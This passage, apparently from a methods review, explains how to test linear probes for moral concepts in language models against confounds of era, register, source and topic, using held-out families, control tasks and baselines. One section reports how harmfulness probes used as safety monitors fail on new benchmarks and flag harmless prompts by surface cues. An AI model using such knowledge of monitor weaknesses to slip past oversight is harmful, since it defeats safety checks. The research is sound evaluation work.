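Finding real texts for every group takes work, so a researcher may want to have a language model rewrite old passages in modern English or modern passages in older English. Modernising old passages can help show how much of the era effect comes from wording. If it raised the scores of both old groups by 2.0, wording would account for about 2.0 of the 3.1 points. The other 1.1 might come from subject matter, or from old wording that the rewriting missed.

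Imitating an older period is harder. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and asked it to continue them in the same style. A separate model, trained to date prose from 1810 to 2009, then estimated a date for each continuation.

Underwood and colleagues compared these estimates with those for real prose, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. They also tried two other ways of producing period prose:

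| Source of the continuations | Divergence from real prose of 1905–1914 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted with one example | 0.310 |
| GPT-4o, prompted with 20 examples | 0.350 |
| A small model trained only on books from 1880–1914 | 0.006 |
| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned on about 2,000 passages from 1905–1914 | 0.002 |

The estimated dates of GPT-4o's continuations peaked in the twenty-first century, and giving it more examples didn't help. Fine-tuned output passed the dating model's check, but that model probably relied on coarse features of style. In a harder test, experts tried to pick the real historical passage from four answers to the same question. They chose the real one 56% of the time and the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time, compared with 25% for each by chance. Text can therefore pass a date classifier even when experts can often recognise it as an imitation.

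Using imitations in only one group can make a bad probe look good. Suppose the researcher has real defences of slavery for the old partial group but fills the old impartial group with prompted imitations. The imitations read as modern, so they score +0.5 instead of the −1.1 that real texts would score. The effect of stance in the old texts then appears to be 2.5 instead of 0.9, and the extra 1.6 comes only from the difference between real and imitated prose.

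To avoid this, she should put all four groups of texts through the same rewriting process, which includes rewriting modern texts into modern English, and compare rewritten texts only with each other. She should also train a classifier to tell real passages from rewritten ones, because a rewritten passage can match the era of a real one and still differ from it in other ways.

Rewriting can change the stance as well. A model might soften a slaveholder's contempt, or give an abolitionist the word "dignity" where he wrote about souls, so readers who don't know the labels have to check the rewritten passages again. The small model trained only on old books doesn't introduce later ideas, but Underwood and colleagues found its prose less coherent than GPT-4o's.

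### Separating style from knowledge of a period

The era effect may combine several things a model represents about a period, such as how people wrote and what they could have known. In *Time Travel Engine*, An, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two in a model's hidden states. They steered the model by adding vectors to its hidden states during generation, which made it write as if in an earlier period.

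To isolate style, they collected sentences with the same meaning in four registers: Old English (450–1150), Middle English (1150–1500), Early Modern English (1500–1700) and Modern English (1700 to the present). They did the same for Chinese. In one set, each sentence says that time waits for no one. They averaged the hidden states for each register, took the differences between the old and modern versions, and applied PCA to those differences. The top components form a style subspace.

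They then split the vector for a period, v, into a part inside this subspace and a remainder:

remainder = v − (projection of v onto the style subspace)

If the remainder contained only knowledge of the period, steering with it should still stop the model from mentioning anything later. They measured leakage, the share of people, inventions and other entities in the model's answers that date from after the target period. Naming Kant in an answer meant for antiquity would count as leakage.

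When An and colleagues removed the style directions with their preferred method, leakage fell from 0.193 to 0.169 in the base version of Qwen2.5-14B, but rose from 0.193 to 0.216 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.276 to 0.359 in Gemma-2-9B. The standard deviations were about 0.2, so the small improvement in Qwen is weak evidence of a clean separation. For the oldest period, removing style noticeably increased leakage. An and colleagues conclude that current models don't fully separate when a text was written from how it was written.

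The sentences may have made the separation less clean. In one set, the modern version says only that the flowers are blooming, while the Early Modern version also mentions their abundance and perfume. The style subspace could therefore include length and descriptive detail. A few directions may also not capture all of style, which would leave some of it in the remainder.

The periods are too broad for the slavery passages, since 1840 and 2015 both count as Modern English. The researcher would need her own sentence pairs, with one version in 1840s prose and the other in today's, matched in content and similar in length. She could then erase the style directions and measure how much of the 3.1-point era effect remains. An and colleagues tested steering, not probing, so their results don't predict how much would remain.

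### When training texts differ in register

Similar confounds can arise when researchers train a model on different texts and then probe it. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned a model on one of three kinds of text: moral narratives, repeated moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and general text without moral content. The probes' peak accuracy was 0.74 or 0.75 in each case.

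Reblitz-Richardson then added random noise to the hidden states at levels of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, and recorded the lowest level that brought a probe's accuracy below 60%. This level averaged 5.63 across the 16 layers after training on the repeated statements, and 6.94 and 7.38 after training on the two kinds of natural text. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that training on moral statements makes a model's representations more fragile.

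The means come from a coarse scale. They exactly match a case where ten layers failed at a noise level of 3 after the repeated statements, compared with seven and six after the natural texts, and every other layer had the maximum value of 10. The whole difference is therefore three or four layers moving by one step on that scale.

Register also varied with the condition, because only one corpus consisted of short, repeated statements. The two natural texts gave similar results even though they differed in moral content. Results were less similar between the two moral corpora, which differed in form. Form or repetition could explain this pattern at least as well as moral instruction. Testing a corpus of repeated non-moral statements, such as "Copper is a metal", would help to distinguish these explanations.

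If a researcher took her narratives from old books and wrote the short statements herself, the two sets would differ in era and register as well as form. She could compare old narratives with old maxims, and new narratives with new statements, to see whether the difference in fragility appears in both periods.

### Changes of meaning

Even real texts from well-matched groups can be hard to compare across periods, because a word's meaning may change. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* gives the example of "gay", which came to denote homosexuality only in the 1930s. The paper's method also places "humiliation" near respect for authority in the early 1800s and near harm in modern texts. If the researcher put "humiliation" in an old and a modern passage to match their vocabulary, the word might mean something different in each.

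Changes in meaning also affect the labels, because a present-day reader may take a word in its modern sense and assign the wrong stance. When Underwood and colleagues asked experts whether passages were plausible for a writer in 1914, the experts agreed 79.4% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correction for chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.554). They also often had to do extra research. Labelling old texts for impartial concern is a different task, but it requires similar knowledge of the period. The researcher should have historians label a sample and report how often they agree, separately for each group. If the old labels are less reliable than the modern ones, the effect of stance will look smaller in old texts even if the probe is perfect.

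### What survives in the archive

Matching can only balance the texts that still exist. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) points out that people had unequal chances to write, publish and have their work preserved. Surviving texts therefore over-represent educated and well-connected people, and digitisation can add to this bias. In the slavery example, published authors would supply most passages on both sides, and enslaved people far fewer. A probe that works on these passages may not work on a dictated testimony or a private letter.

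Yakura and colleagues ran into this problem in an experiment with 240 people. Half talked to a model trained only on text from before 1930, and half to a modern model. Afterwards, those who had talked to the older model rated the moral values of people a century ago lower, while their ratings of people today hardly changed. Yakura and colleagues don't attribute this to the 1930 cut-off alone, because the models also differed in size, style and ability. They suggest comparing the older model with a modern one of the same design and training budget, and using texts with the same style. A researcher who probes an old model and a modern one would need the same controls.

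### Topics that both periods can share

Sometimes a period lacks one of the stances on a topic. Few people today publish open defences of slavery, so the modern partial group can't easily be about slavery. If the researcher fills it with texts about refugees instead, topic becomes a confound again. She needs topics on which people in both periods took both sides.

Yakura and colleagues had a similar problem when choosing moral questions for their two models. They started with about 420 questions from long-running opinion surveys and kept those that:

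- would make sense to someone before 1930
- asked for a moral evaluation and not a fact
- contained no explicit moral vocabulary
- mattered both then and now

Only 12 questions remained. One came from a 1936 poll about married women who earned money even though their husbands could support them. The researchers turned each question into an unfinished sentence, so that a model or a person had to supply both a verdict and a reason.

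The same criteria can help to choose topics for the impartial-concern probe. With 1840 in place of 1930, some hypothetical candidates might fare as follows:

| Topic | Result |
|---|---|
| Sending grain to a foreign famine while bread is dear at home | Passes |
| Letting asylum seekers join a public health insurance scheme | Fails, because a reader in 1840 would not understand it |
| Whether foreign workers lower wages | Fails, because it asks for a fact |
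| Treating enemy prisoners cruelly | Fails, because "cruelly" already contains a verdict |
| Returning a fugitive slave to his owner | Fails, because it is no longer a live question |

The famine topic could supply all four groups, with letters for and against sending grain in the 1840s and articles for and against food aid today. The researcher would still have to check that both sides discuss the same costs and the same people. If only two or three topics pass this check, she can match era and topic together, but her results will apply to concern for outsiders in those situations, not yet to impartial concern in general.

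## Testing on scenario families left out of training

A probe trained on letters about sending grain to a famine might learn to detect concern for outsiders, or just the way people write when they want to send grain. More letters about the same famine can't separate these explanations. In a held-out family test, the researcher trains the probe on some scenario families and tests it on one left out of training, such as passages about prisoners of war.

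### What counts as a family

A scenario family is a group of texts that share a situation, a template or a source, and that therefore have to stay together when a researcher splits her data. She can leave texts out at several levels:

| Left out | Example | What no longer helps the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | Both versions of one text about a tannery | Details that occur only in that pair |
| Template | Every text with the frame "The council moved the … to protect …" | The wording of that frame |
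| Topic | Every text about polluted water | The events and vocabulary of that topic |
| Source | Every text from one archive or benchmark | That source's format, editing and choice of texts |

Leaving out individual pairs is the least demanding of these tests, because the training set still contains other pairs with the same template and topic. Stricter tests leave out every minimal pair built from a given template, or every pair from a given period.

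The levels overlap, since an archive may cover many topics and a topic may appear in several archives. To test the probe on famine letters from a new archive, the researcher has to remove that archive from the training data. If she wants the topic to be new too, she also has to remove the famine letters in every other archive. To claim that the probe detects impartial concern in general, she has to leave out topics. She has to leave out sources too if other people will use the probe on texts she didn't collect.

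Moral classifiers perform worse on new data. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) reports results for BERT classifiers on Reddit comments labelled by moral foundation. The ordinary classifier had an AUROC of 0.896 for care and 0.869 for authority, while an out-of-distribution version had 0.823 and 0.775. These classifiers read text rather than another model's hidden states, but a probe trained on the same kind of labels has the same problem.

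### Running the test

1. Assign every text to a family before splitting the data, and put near-duplicates in the same family. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news dataset, describes duplicates that span the training and test sets as a recognised form of leakage.
2. Check that every family contains both labels, preferably in equal numbers.
3. Set one family aside. Choose the layer, the penalty on large weights and the threshold using only the other families.
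4. Train the probe on those other families and test it on the one set aside.
5. Repeat this until every family has been the test family once.
6. Report the result for every family, including the worst, along with the mean.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) carried out step 3 by running a second round of held-out tests inside the first. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones that use similar alarming words, and sorted the prompts into eight groups, each with a type of safe prompt and its unsafe counterparts. With one group set aside, Tsatsos fitted a difference of means on six of the other seven groups and scored it on the seventh. Tsatsos repeated this until each of the seven had been scored, then chose the layer with the best average. In one model the chosen layer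 ranged from 27 to 45, depending on which group was set aside.

The mean in step 6 can hide a complete failure. Shi's probe for rule and consequence framing succeeded on three held-out sources but failed on a fourth, questions from the deontology part of ETHICS. The headline accuracy of 0.967 is the mean of only the three sources on which the probe succeeded. Including the fourth lowers the mean to 0.854.

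Shi also points out that the direction trained without the deontology questions had a cosine similarity of 0.835 with the direction trained on everything, and takes this as a sign that the direction is stable. But three of the four sources are in both training sets, so we would expect similar directions even if both mostly represented the wording of those three sources.

### An example with eight families

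Suppose the researcher has written 50 contrast pairs for impartial concern on each of eight topics, making 800 texts. She leaves out each topic in turn and gets these hypothetical accuracies:

| Topic left out | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Famine relief | 0.91 |
| Prisoners of war | 0.88 |
| Shipwrecks | 0.84 |
| Epidemics | 0.79 |
| Polluted rivers | 0.74 |
| Foreign workers' pay | 0.66 |
| Fishing rights | 0.58 |
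| Tariffs | 0.52 |

The mean is 0.74. How precise that figure is depends on what she treats as her sample. If she treats the 800 texts as independent, the 95% interval is

0.74 ± 1.96 × √(0.74 × 0.26 / 800) = 0.74 ± 0.03

or about 0.71 to 0.77. If she treats the eight families as the sample, she uses the standard deviation of their accuracies, which is 0.142, and the value 2.365 from Student's t distribution with seven degrees of freedom:

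0.74 ± 2.365 × 0.142 / √8 = 0.74 ± 0.12

This gives about 0.62 to 0.86.

The narrow interval estimates the probe's accuracy on more texts about the same eight topics. The wide one estimates its average accuracy across topics of this kind, including ones she hasn't written about. She wants to know whether the probe detects impartial concern beyond her own examples, so she needs the wide interval. For that purpose, her 800 texts provide about as much information as 76 independent ones.

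Chance alone doesn't explain the differences in accuracy between topics. If the true accuracy were 0.74 on every topic, with 100 texts per topic, the eight results would have a standard deviation of about 0.044, less than a third of the observed standard deviation. The lowest of the eight would average about 0.68, but the lowest observed was 0.52.

Most of the variation is between topics, so using 500 pairs per topic instead of 50 would only narrow the interval from ±0.12 to ±0.11. Doubling the number of topics to 16 would narrow it to about ±0.08, if the new topics varied as much as the old ones.

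Even the wide interval describes an average over topics, not the next topic she might try. For a single new topic, the range is

0.74 ± 2.365 × 0.142 × √(1 + 1/8) = 0.74 ± 0.36

which runs from 0.38 to the maximum of 1. Eight families with such uneven results therefore say very little about a ninth.

The interval for the mean is also somewhat too narrow, because the eight probes' results are not independent. Any two of the probes share six of their seven training groups, as Tsatsos notes about a design with the same number of groups. A single dataset doesn't show how much wider the interval should be. The calculation also assumes that the topics are a random sample of those she cares about, but she chose them herself.

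The results for individual topics may be more useful than the mean. The probe does best on topics that involve physical suffering and worst on economic ones, so it may be detecting sympathy for people in pain, which would add a new rival explanation to her table. She could test this with texts about tariffs that ruin foreign families, and with dry texts about administering famine relief.

### Transfer between the five parts of ETHICS

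The most extensive test of this kind on ethical probes used the five parts of ETHICS as families. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) asked whether language models represent deontology, utilitarianism, virtue, justice and commonsense morality separately or reduce them all to "good" and "bad". They turned every scenario into a question with answers A and B, and trained logistic regressions on the last token's hidden state in six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They then tested each probe, at a layer about 65% of the way through the model, on the four parts it wasn't trained on.

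In Llama-3.3-70B, the probes did well on the scenario families they were trained on, reaching 95% accuracy for virtue and 84% for utilitarianism at their best layers. Their accuracy on other families was much lower and varied widely. A probe trained on deontology had 67% accuracy on virtue, while one trained on commonsense morality had 51% on justice, which is close to chance. The probes were also overconfident on some of the failed transfers, where the probability they assigned to their answers differed from their actual accuracy by more than 40 percentage points on average.

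Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan also looked for scenarios on which the deontology and utilitarianism probes disagreed. If p_d and p_u are the two probes' probabilities, and each probe's confidence c is twice the distance of its probability from 0.5, their conflict score is

C = |p_d − p_u| × (the smaller of c_d and c_u)

With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.10, for example, the score is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The researchers had three of the models answer each selected scenario ten times. Answers varied more when the conflict score was higher, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.36. The researchers acknowledge that harder scenarios might cause both the disagreement between probes and the variation in answers, and they did not control for difficulty.

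After submitting the paper, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan ran further checks that weakened their original interpretation. The probes failed the paraphrase test mentioned earlier. In another check, adding the probe directions to the hidden states changed whether the model preferred answer A or answer B but did not improve its ethical accuracy. They conclude that the probes depend partly on surface features of the benchmark and may capture the structure of the task instead of its ethical content. The hidden state at the end of the prompt may already indicate which letter the model is about to give, and the probes may have learned to detect that.

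They still argue that the uneven transfer can't come from surface cues, because probes that had learned generic cues would transfer equally well everywhere. This argument only works if every part contains the same cues to the same degree. Suppose there are two datasets, A and B, and a probe can see only two surface cues. One is the presence of a negative word, which predicts the label in 90% of the texts in A and 70% of those in B. The other is length, which predicts the label in 95% of the texts in B but is unrelated to it in A. If the cues are otherwise independent, a probe trained on A follows the negative words, and one trained on B follows length:

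| | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on A** | 90% | 70% |
| **Trained on B** | 50% | 95% |

Neither probe contains any ethical information, yet transfer is 70% in one direction and at chance level in the other.

The parts of ETHICS differ in construction, and each part's prompts contain a different question. The label's meaning also differs, since in the utilitarian part it records whether the better scenario comes first or second. Finding the same patterns across models wouldn't rule out surface cues, because all the models are given the same texts.

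A better check would be to train a word-count classifier on each part and test it on the other four. If its results were uneven in the same places as the probe's, the datasets would be the likely cause. Otherwise, the researchers could rewrite all the scenarios with one common question and see whether the uneven transfer remains. They should also report AUROC, in case the thresholds didn't carry over.

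### When the source gives away the label

Harmfulness is closely related to the ethical concepts discussed so far, and researchers have tested probes for it on far more datasets. These probes often have a source confound, because the harmful prompts come from misuse benchmarks and the harmless ones from collections of ordinary instructions. A probe can then succeed by identifying which source a prompt came from.

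In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one set of harmful prompts and one set of harmless prompts. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same two sets, but ranged from 0% to 43.4% across seven models on harmful prompts from two other benchmarks. Each of these benchmark test sets contains only harmful prompts, so a misplaced threshold could produce much of the drop, but not all of it. In one model, the probe flagged about 10% of the harmless prompts from a new set and none of the harmful prompts from one of the new benchmarks, so it ranked those flagged harmless prompts above every prompt in that benchmark.

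Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured the effect on a larger scale, with about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Some prompts were attempts to misuse a language model and the rest were harmless. Fomin merged two similar datasets, then left out each of the resulting 17 in turn, training a probe on the other 16 and testing it on the one left out. In Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.996 with random splits and 0.912 with whole datasets left out. The gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points across the four models Fomin compared. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on the left-out dataset ranged from 42.8% to 99.6%.

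The figure of 0.912 is hard to interpret because it pools scores from 17 separately trained probes. If one probe generally gives higher scores than another, the pooled AUROC falls even when both rank their own test prompts perfectly. Fomin couldn't calculate a separate AUROC for every dataset, since six contain only misuse and five contain only harmless prompts. In those 11 datasets, anything that identifies the source also gives the label. But the gap between random splits and held-out datasets also appeared in five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt, where it was 12.5 points.

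A linear classifier identified a prompt's source dataset from hidden states with 89.1% accuracy. Fomin then removed the 16 directions that best predicted the dataset, hoping the harmfulness probe would generalise better, but the probe's held-out accuracy fell by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions changed it by 0.02 points. Some information about harm therefore seems to lie along the same directions as information about the source, so researchers can't count on removing a source confound after collecting the data.

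Such a probe can succeed even when the model has not learned the concept. In an exploratory report on Olmo 3 7B, a model with published versions from throughout its training, Maruyama and Pace trained a probe to distinguish harmful prompts in one dataset from harmless prompts in another. AUROC was already about 0.9 near the start of training, when the model could not have learned what harm is. Different words have different vectors even in an untrained model, so the probe only had to detect which words occurred. When the test prompts shared fewer words with the training prompts, AUROC at this stage was between 0.6 and 0.8.

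The best remedy is to take both labels from every source, as XSTest does. In the running example, the human-rights reports all have one label and the defences of slavery all have the other. If the researcher leaves out either source, every remaining passage has the same label, so she can't train a probe. To run a held-out source test, she needs passages with and without impartial concern from at least two sources.

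### False alarms on harmless prompts

If a source confound makes alarming words rare in the harmless training prompts, the probe can rely on those words to detect harm. It should then wrongly flag harmless prompts that contain them.

Wang and colleagues tested this with the safe prompts from XSTest, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). Their probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of these prompts as harmful. The form of the question also mattered. When the researchers replaced the harmful part of a prompt with something innocent but kept the sentence structure, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread, the probes classified only 8% to 37% of the new prompts as harmless.

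Tsatsos used XSTest for training as well as testing, so alarming words appeared under both labels. On prompt types left out of training, the probes had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93 in four models, compared with 0.73 for the best classifier that used only the text. They beat that classifier on all eight held-out groups in all four models. This is good evidence that the probes detect something beyond individual words. They were about as accurate when Tsatsos applied them, unchanged, to newer models built from the original ones.

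The advantage was smaller on prompts from another source. Tsatsos tested the same probes on OR-Bench, a benchmark that includes harmless prompts that sound harmful:

| | XSTest, held-out groups | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the probes | 0.88 to 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.84 |
| AUROC of the best text classifier | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Advantage of the probes | 0.15 to 0.20 | 0.03 to 0.20 |

At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that only sounded harmful. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions and 59% to 81% of the prompts labelled toxic. Tsatsos concludes that the probes respond partly to the appearance of harm.

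These false-alarm rates are lower than the 40% to 80% that Wang and colleagues found, and putting alarming words under both labels may have helped. But the two studies used different models, layers and test prompts, so comparing them doesn't establish that it did. OR-Bench's labels are also uncertain because they come from automated moderation, and people might consider some of the prompts counted as false alarms harmful.

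The drop from XSTest to OR-Bench shows why it matters whether a test uses new prompt types or a new benchmark. Leaving out whole prompt types was a demanding test by the usual standards, but all the types came from the same benchmark. A probe for impartial concern could likewise do well on texts by one researcher covering eight topics and much worse on letters from a newspaper archive.

### Shortcuts that families share

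A probe can also pass a test on a held-out family by relying on a confound that the new family shares with the training families. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) found this problem in question answering. It took shortcuts known from SQuAD, a standard collection of questions about short passages, and measured how much models trained on other collections relied on them. With two exceptions, those models relied on the shortcuts at least as much as a model trained on SQuAD did. A model that uses such a shortcut could do well on several of these collections, so its success on a new one would be weak evidence that it had learned to answer questions properly.

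The same could happen with the eight topics if the researcher always wrote the impartial texts in a slightly gentler tone. The probe could then use tone for every topic, including the one left out, and leaving out more topics would not expose this. She would need to test on a family in which the suspected confound is absent or reversed, such as harsh letters that insist on fair treatment for foreigners and gentle letters that ignore them.

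*When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake-news and sarcasm detection, recommends combining the ordinary test with a test on another dataset and a test that controls for length. Each can reveal a problem that the others miss.

### What a failure can mean

When a probe fails on a new family, the researcher should first rule out simple causes. If accuracy is low but AUROC is high, only the threshold is wrong. If people who haven't seen the labels disagree about how to label the texts, the family may be badly written. The researcher can also train a probe on the failing family alone, leaving out one template at a time. If that probe also fails, the model may not represent the distinction there in a form a linear probe can read.

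The failure of Wang and colleagues' probes on new datasets doesn't show that the models lacked the concept of harmfulness. When asked directly whether prompts were harmful, three of the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in each of four datasets.

If the probe trained inside the family succeeds, the model does represent something there that the original probe missed. The original probe may have learned the topics of its training families. But the concept itself may also take a different form in the new family, and a simple model shows why it's hard to tell these apart. Suppose that in family i the texts with the concept have hidden states centred on c + uᵢ, and the texts without it on −(c + uᵢ). The vector c is the same in all families, and uᵢ belongs to one family only. All these vectors are at right angles to each other, and the noise in each entry has variance 1.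 With unlimited texts from k families, a difference-of-means probe has a direction proportional to

c + (u₁ + … + u_k) / k

and its accuracy on a new family is

Φ(|c|² / √(|c|² + |u|²/k))

where |u| is the length of each uᵢ. If |u| is 2 and |c| is 1, the accuracies are:

| Families in training | Accuracy on the training families | Accuracy on a new family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 67% |
| 2 | 96% | 72% |
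| 4 | 92% | 76% |
| 8 | 89% | 79% |
| Unlimited | 84% | 84% |

Adding training families makes the probe worse on the families it was trained on and better on new ones, because averaging shrinks the parts specific to single families and leaves the shared part unchanged. If c were zero, accuracy on a new family would stay at 50% however many families the researcher added. She can therefore repeat her test with two, four and seven training families. If accuracy rises on the family where the probe failed, that family shares something with the others and the probe needs more varied training families. If accuracy stays near 50%, the families probably have little or nothing in common that a linear probe could find.

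The table would look the same whether uᵢ was a confound, such as the vocabulary of tariffs, or the form that concern for outsiders takes in that topic. The second possibility is realistic for ethical concepts. Yu and colleagues report that the five moral foundations correspond to highly separable directions, so a probe trained on care might fail on loyalty even with perfectly matched texts. Maruyama and Pace found that seven categories of harm kept distinct directions throughout training, and that privacy violations remained the furthest from harm in general. Their evidence is weaker because much of the pattern was visible before training and may come from differences in vocabulary.

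The researcher could separate the two possibilities by rewriting the famine and tariff texts in a crossed design, so that no word, tone or outcome correlates with the label in either topic. If probes then transfer better between the topics, confounds caused much of the failure. If probes trained within each topic still do well but don't transfer, the model more likely represents the two kinds of concern differently.

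In that case she has to reconsider what her probe measures. She may have grouped two things under one name, say pity for strangers who suffer and fairness towards strangers who trade. She could train a separate probe for each, or keep the original and rename it a probe for concern about outsiders' suffering. If she dropped the tariff texts and kept the name "impartial concern", the mean would rise to 0.77 across the remaining seven results, but the name would still cover cases like tariffs, on which the probe does poorly.

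## Baselines and statistical corrections

The average accuracy of 0.74 over eight topics beats guessing, but the researcher also has to know how well the rival explanations would do. Each of the usual comparisons answers a different doubt:

| Doubt | Comparison | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The result is luck, or test labels leaked into training | The same probe trained on shuffled labels | Every confound |
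| The probe memorised words or documents | A control task | Confounds that go with the real label |
| Vocabulary alone predicts the label | A word-count classifier, which gives the lexical floor | Surface cues that word counts don't record |
| Length, date or source predicts the label | A classifier that sees only those properties | Any property nobody listed |
| The label is readable without anything the model learned | The same probe on an untrained model | Confounds the model learned to represent |
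| The hidden states add nothing to a known confound | Conditional probing | Confounds measured badly or not at all |

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses shuffled labels to check that hidden states and labels are associated at all, and separately uses word fragments to measure how well the surface text predicts the labels. It also trains probes on hidden states randomly compressed to 64 numbers. According to the paper, this last comparison is not a chance baseline, because the compressed states keep part of the original information.

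### Control tasks and selectivity

A successful probe may reveal what the hidden states contain, or it may have learned the task from its own training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tried to separate the two. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe gives each word one of 45 tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and used it for every occurrence of that word. If "run" drew the adjective tag, it counted as an adjective in every sentence. These tags follow no grammatical pattern, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They then defined

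selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and compared several probes on one layer of ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger network scored 0.1 points higher on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the control task, so its slight advantage on the real task may only reflect a greater capacity to memorise. Shrinking the network restored much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to regularise such networks, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

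Suppose the 1,000 passages in the running example come from only 60 documents. The researcher could build a control task by giving each document, rather than each word, a random label. She applies that label to all of the document's passages and splits the passages at random as before. If the probe scores 90% on this task, it can recognise documents, and its 97% on the real task may depend heavily on that. Her selectivity would be only 7 points. If she tested the probe only on documents held out of training, accuracy on the control task would drop to about 50%.

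Hewitt and Liang meant the control task to measure what the probe can learn by itself. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, objected that control-task accuracy also depends on the hidden states. They ran a similar tagging control on GPT-2 and on an untrained copy with random parameters. The linear probe's control accuracy was 48.75% on the trained model and 35.76% on the untrained one. If control accuracy depended only on the probe, the two figures would be the same. The probe can probably identify words more easily from the trained model's hidden states.

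They also tested a method that uses no separate probe, in which they trained a prefix that makes GPT-2 produce the tag itself:

| Method | Tagging, trained model | Control task, trained model | Selectivity | Tagging, untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 |
| Neural network probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 |
| Trained prefix | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 |

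The prefix has the lowest selectivity of the three methods, which is the worst result on that check. But it also learns the least from an untrained model, which is the best result on the other check. Always guessing the most common tag would give 12.58% there. Selectivity is a reasonable way to compare probes on the same hidden states, but differences between models or layers are harder to interpret. In a related case, Hewitt and Liang found that accuracy was 0.6 points lower on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but selectivity was 5.4 points higher, perhaps because the first layer makes word identity easier to read.

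### Why shuffled labels miss confounds

Many probing studies shuffle the labels of the training texts. Each shuffled label belongs to one text, so memorising it doesn't help with new texts. The researcher's probe has enough capacity to fit any labels on its 800 training passages. Whatever its capacity, its accuracy on test passages should average about 50% over many shuffles. A much higher average would suggest that test labels had leaked into training.

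Shuffling the labels breaks their link to both the concept and the confounds. In the two-coordinate model with a = 1, b = 2 and r = 0.9, a probe that uses only style scores 93% with the real labels, and one that uses only the concept scores 84%. Both average 50% with shuffled labels. The gap between real and shuffled scores is therefore 43 points for the style probe and 34 for the concept probe, so the style probe looks better by this measure.

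Some studies infer too much from this gap. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) divides the gap by the accuracy with shuffled labels and treats values above about 0.5 as a sign of "genuine" linguistic patterns. The style-only probe would score (0.93 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.86.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tests probes for whether answers to medical questions are correct. AUROC was 0.71 to 0.77 with the real labels and averaged 0.488 with shuffled ones. The paper concludes that the probe does not read "spurious structure", but if correct answers were longer, a probe that detected only length would show the same drop. With shuffled labels, the best layer reached up to 0.622, so a researcher who reports her best layer should compare it with the best layer under shuffled labels,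 not with 0.5.

*From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a study of probes for ten emotions, shows how much the choice of baseline matters. The best probe classified 63.6% of the test descriptions correctly, which is 53 points better than the shuffled control (10.6%) but only nine points better than a word-count classifier (54.6%).

Shuffling is most useful when a dataset is small. In an independent project on legal principles, a language model scored 49 landmark opinions of the US Supreme Court for how much each relied on five principles, such as free expression and due process. The experimenter used ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, to predict these scores from the hidden states of other models. With only 49 opinions and many entries in each hidden state, a good fit could easily be luck. Fits to the real scores beat fits to shuffled scores more than 99% of the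 time for all but one of the instruction-tuned models, but not consistently for the base models.

This makes luck an unlikely explanation for the instruction-tuned models' results, but it doesn't separate a legal principle from its usual topics. Free-expression cases often involve newspapers and protests, and federalism cases involve state governments, so a regression on word counts could pass the same test.

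A restricted shuffle can control for a known confound such as period. The researcher swaps labels only among texts from the same period, so period predicts the shuffled labels as well as the real ones. If we shuffle only among texts of the same style in the two-coordinate model, the style-only probe scores 93% with either set of labels, and its apparent advantage disappears. The concept-only probe scores 84% with the real labels and 78% with the shuffled ones. The gap is small because style and concept nearly always occur together, so most swaps exchange identical labels. The slavery passages don't allow this test because all passages from the same period have the same label.

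### Nuisance classifiers and untrained models

A nuisance classifier uses only properties that should be irrelevant to the concept. The researcher used classifiers of this kind, for length and sentiment, to check her pairs. If they perform poorly, she has some reassurance, but only about those properties.

An untrained model has the usual architecture but random parameters. Its hidden states still differ from word to word, so a linear probe tagged 38.84% of words correctly in the GPT-2 experiment. These differences also explain the early success of Maruyama and Pace's harm probe. The untrained baseline measures how well a probe can do without anything the model has learned. But models also learn about style and period during training, so a probe that detects only period could beat this baseline by a wide margin.

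### Conditional probing

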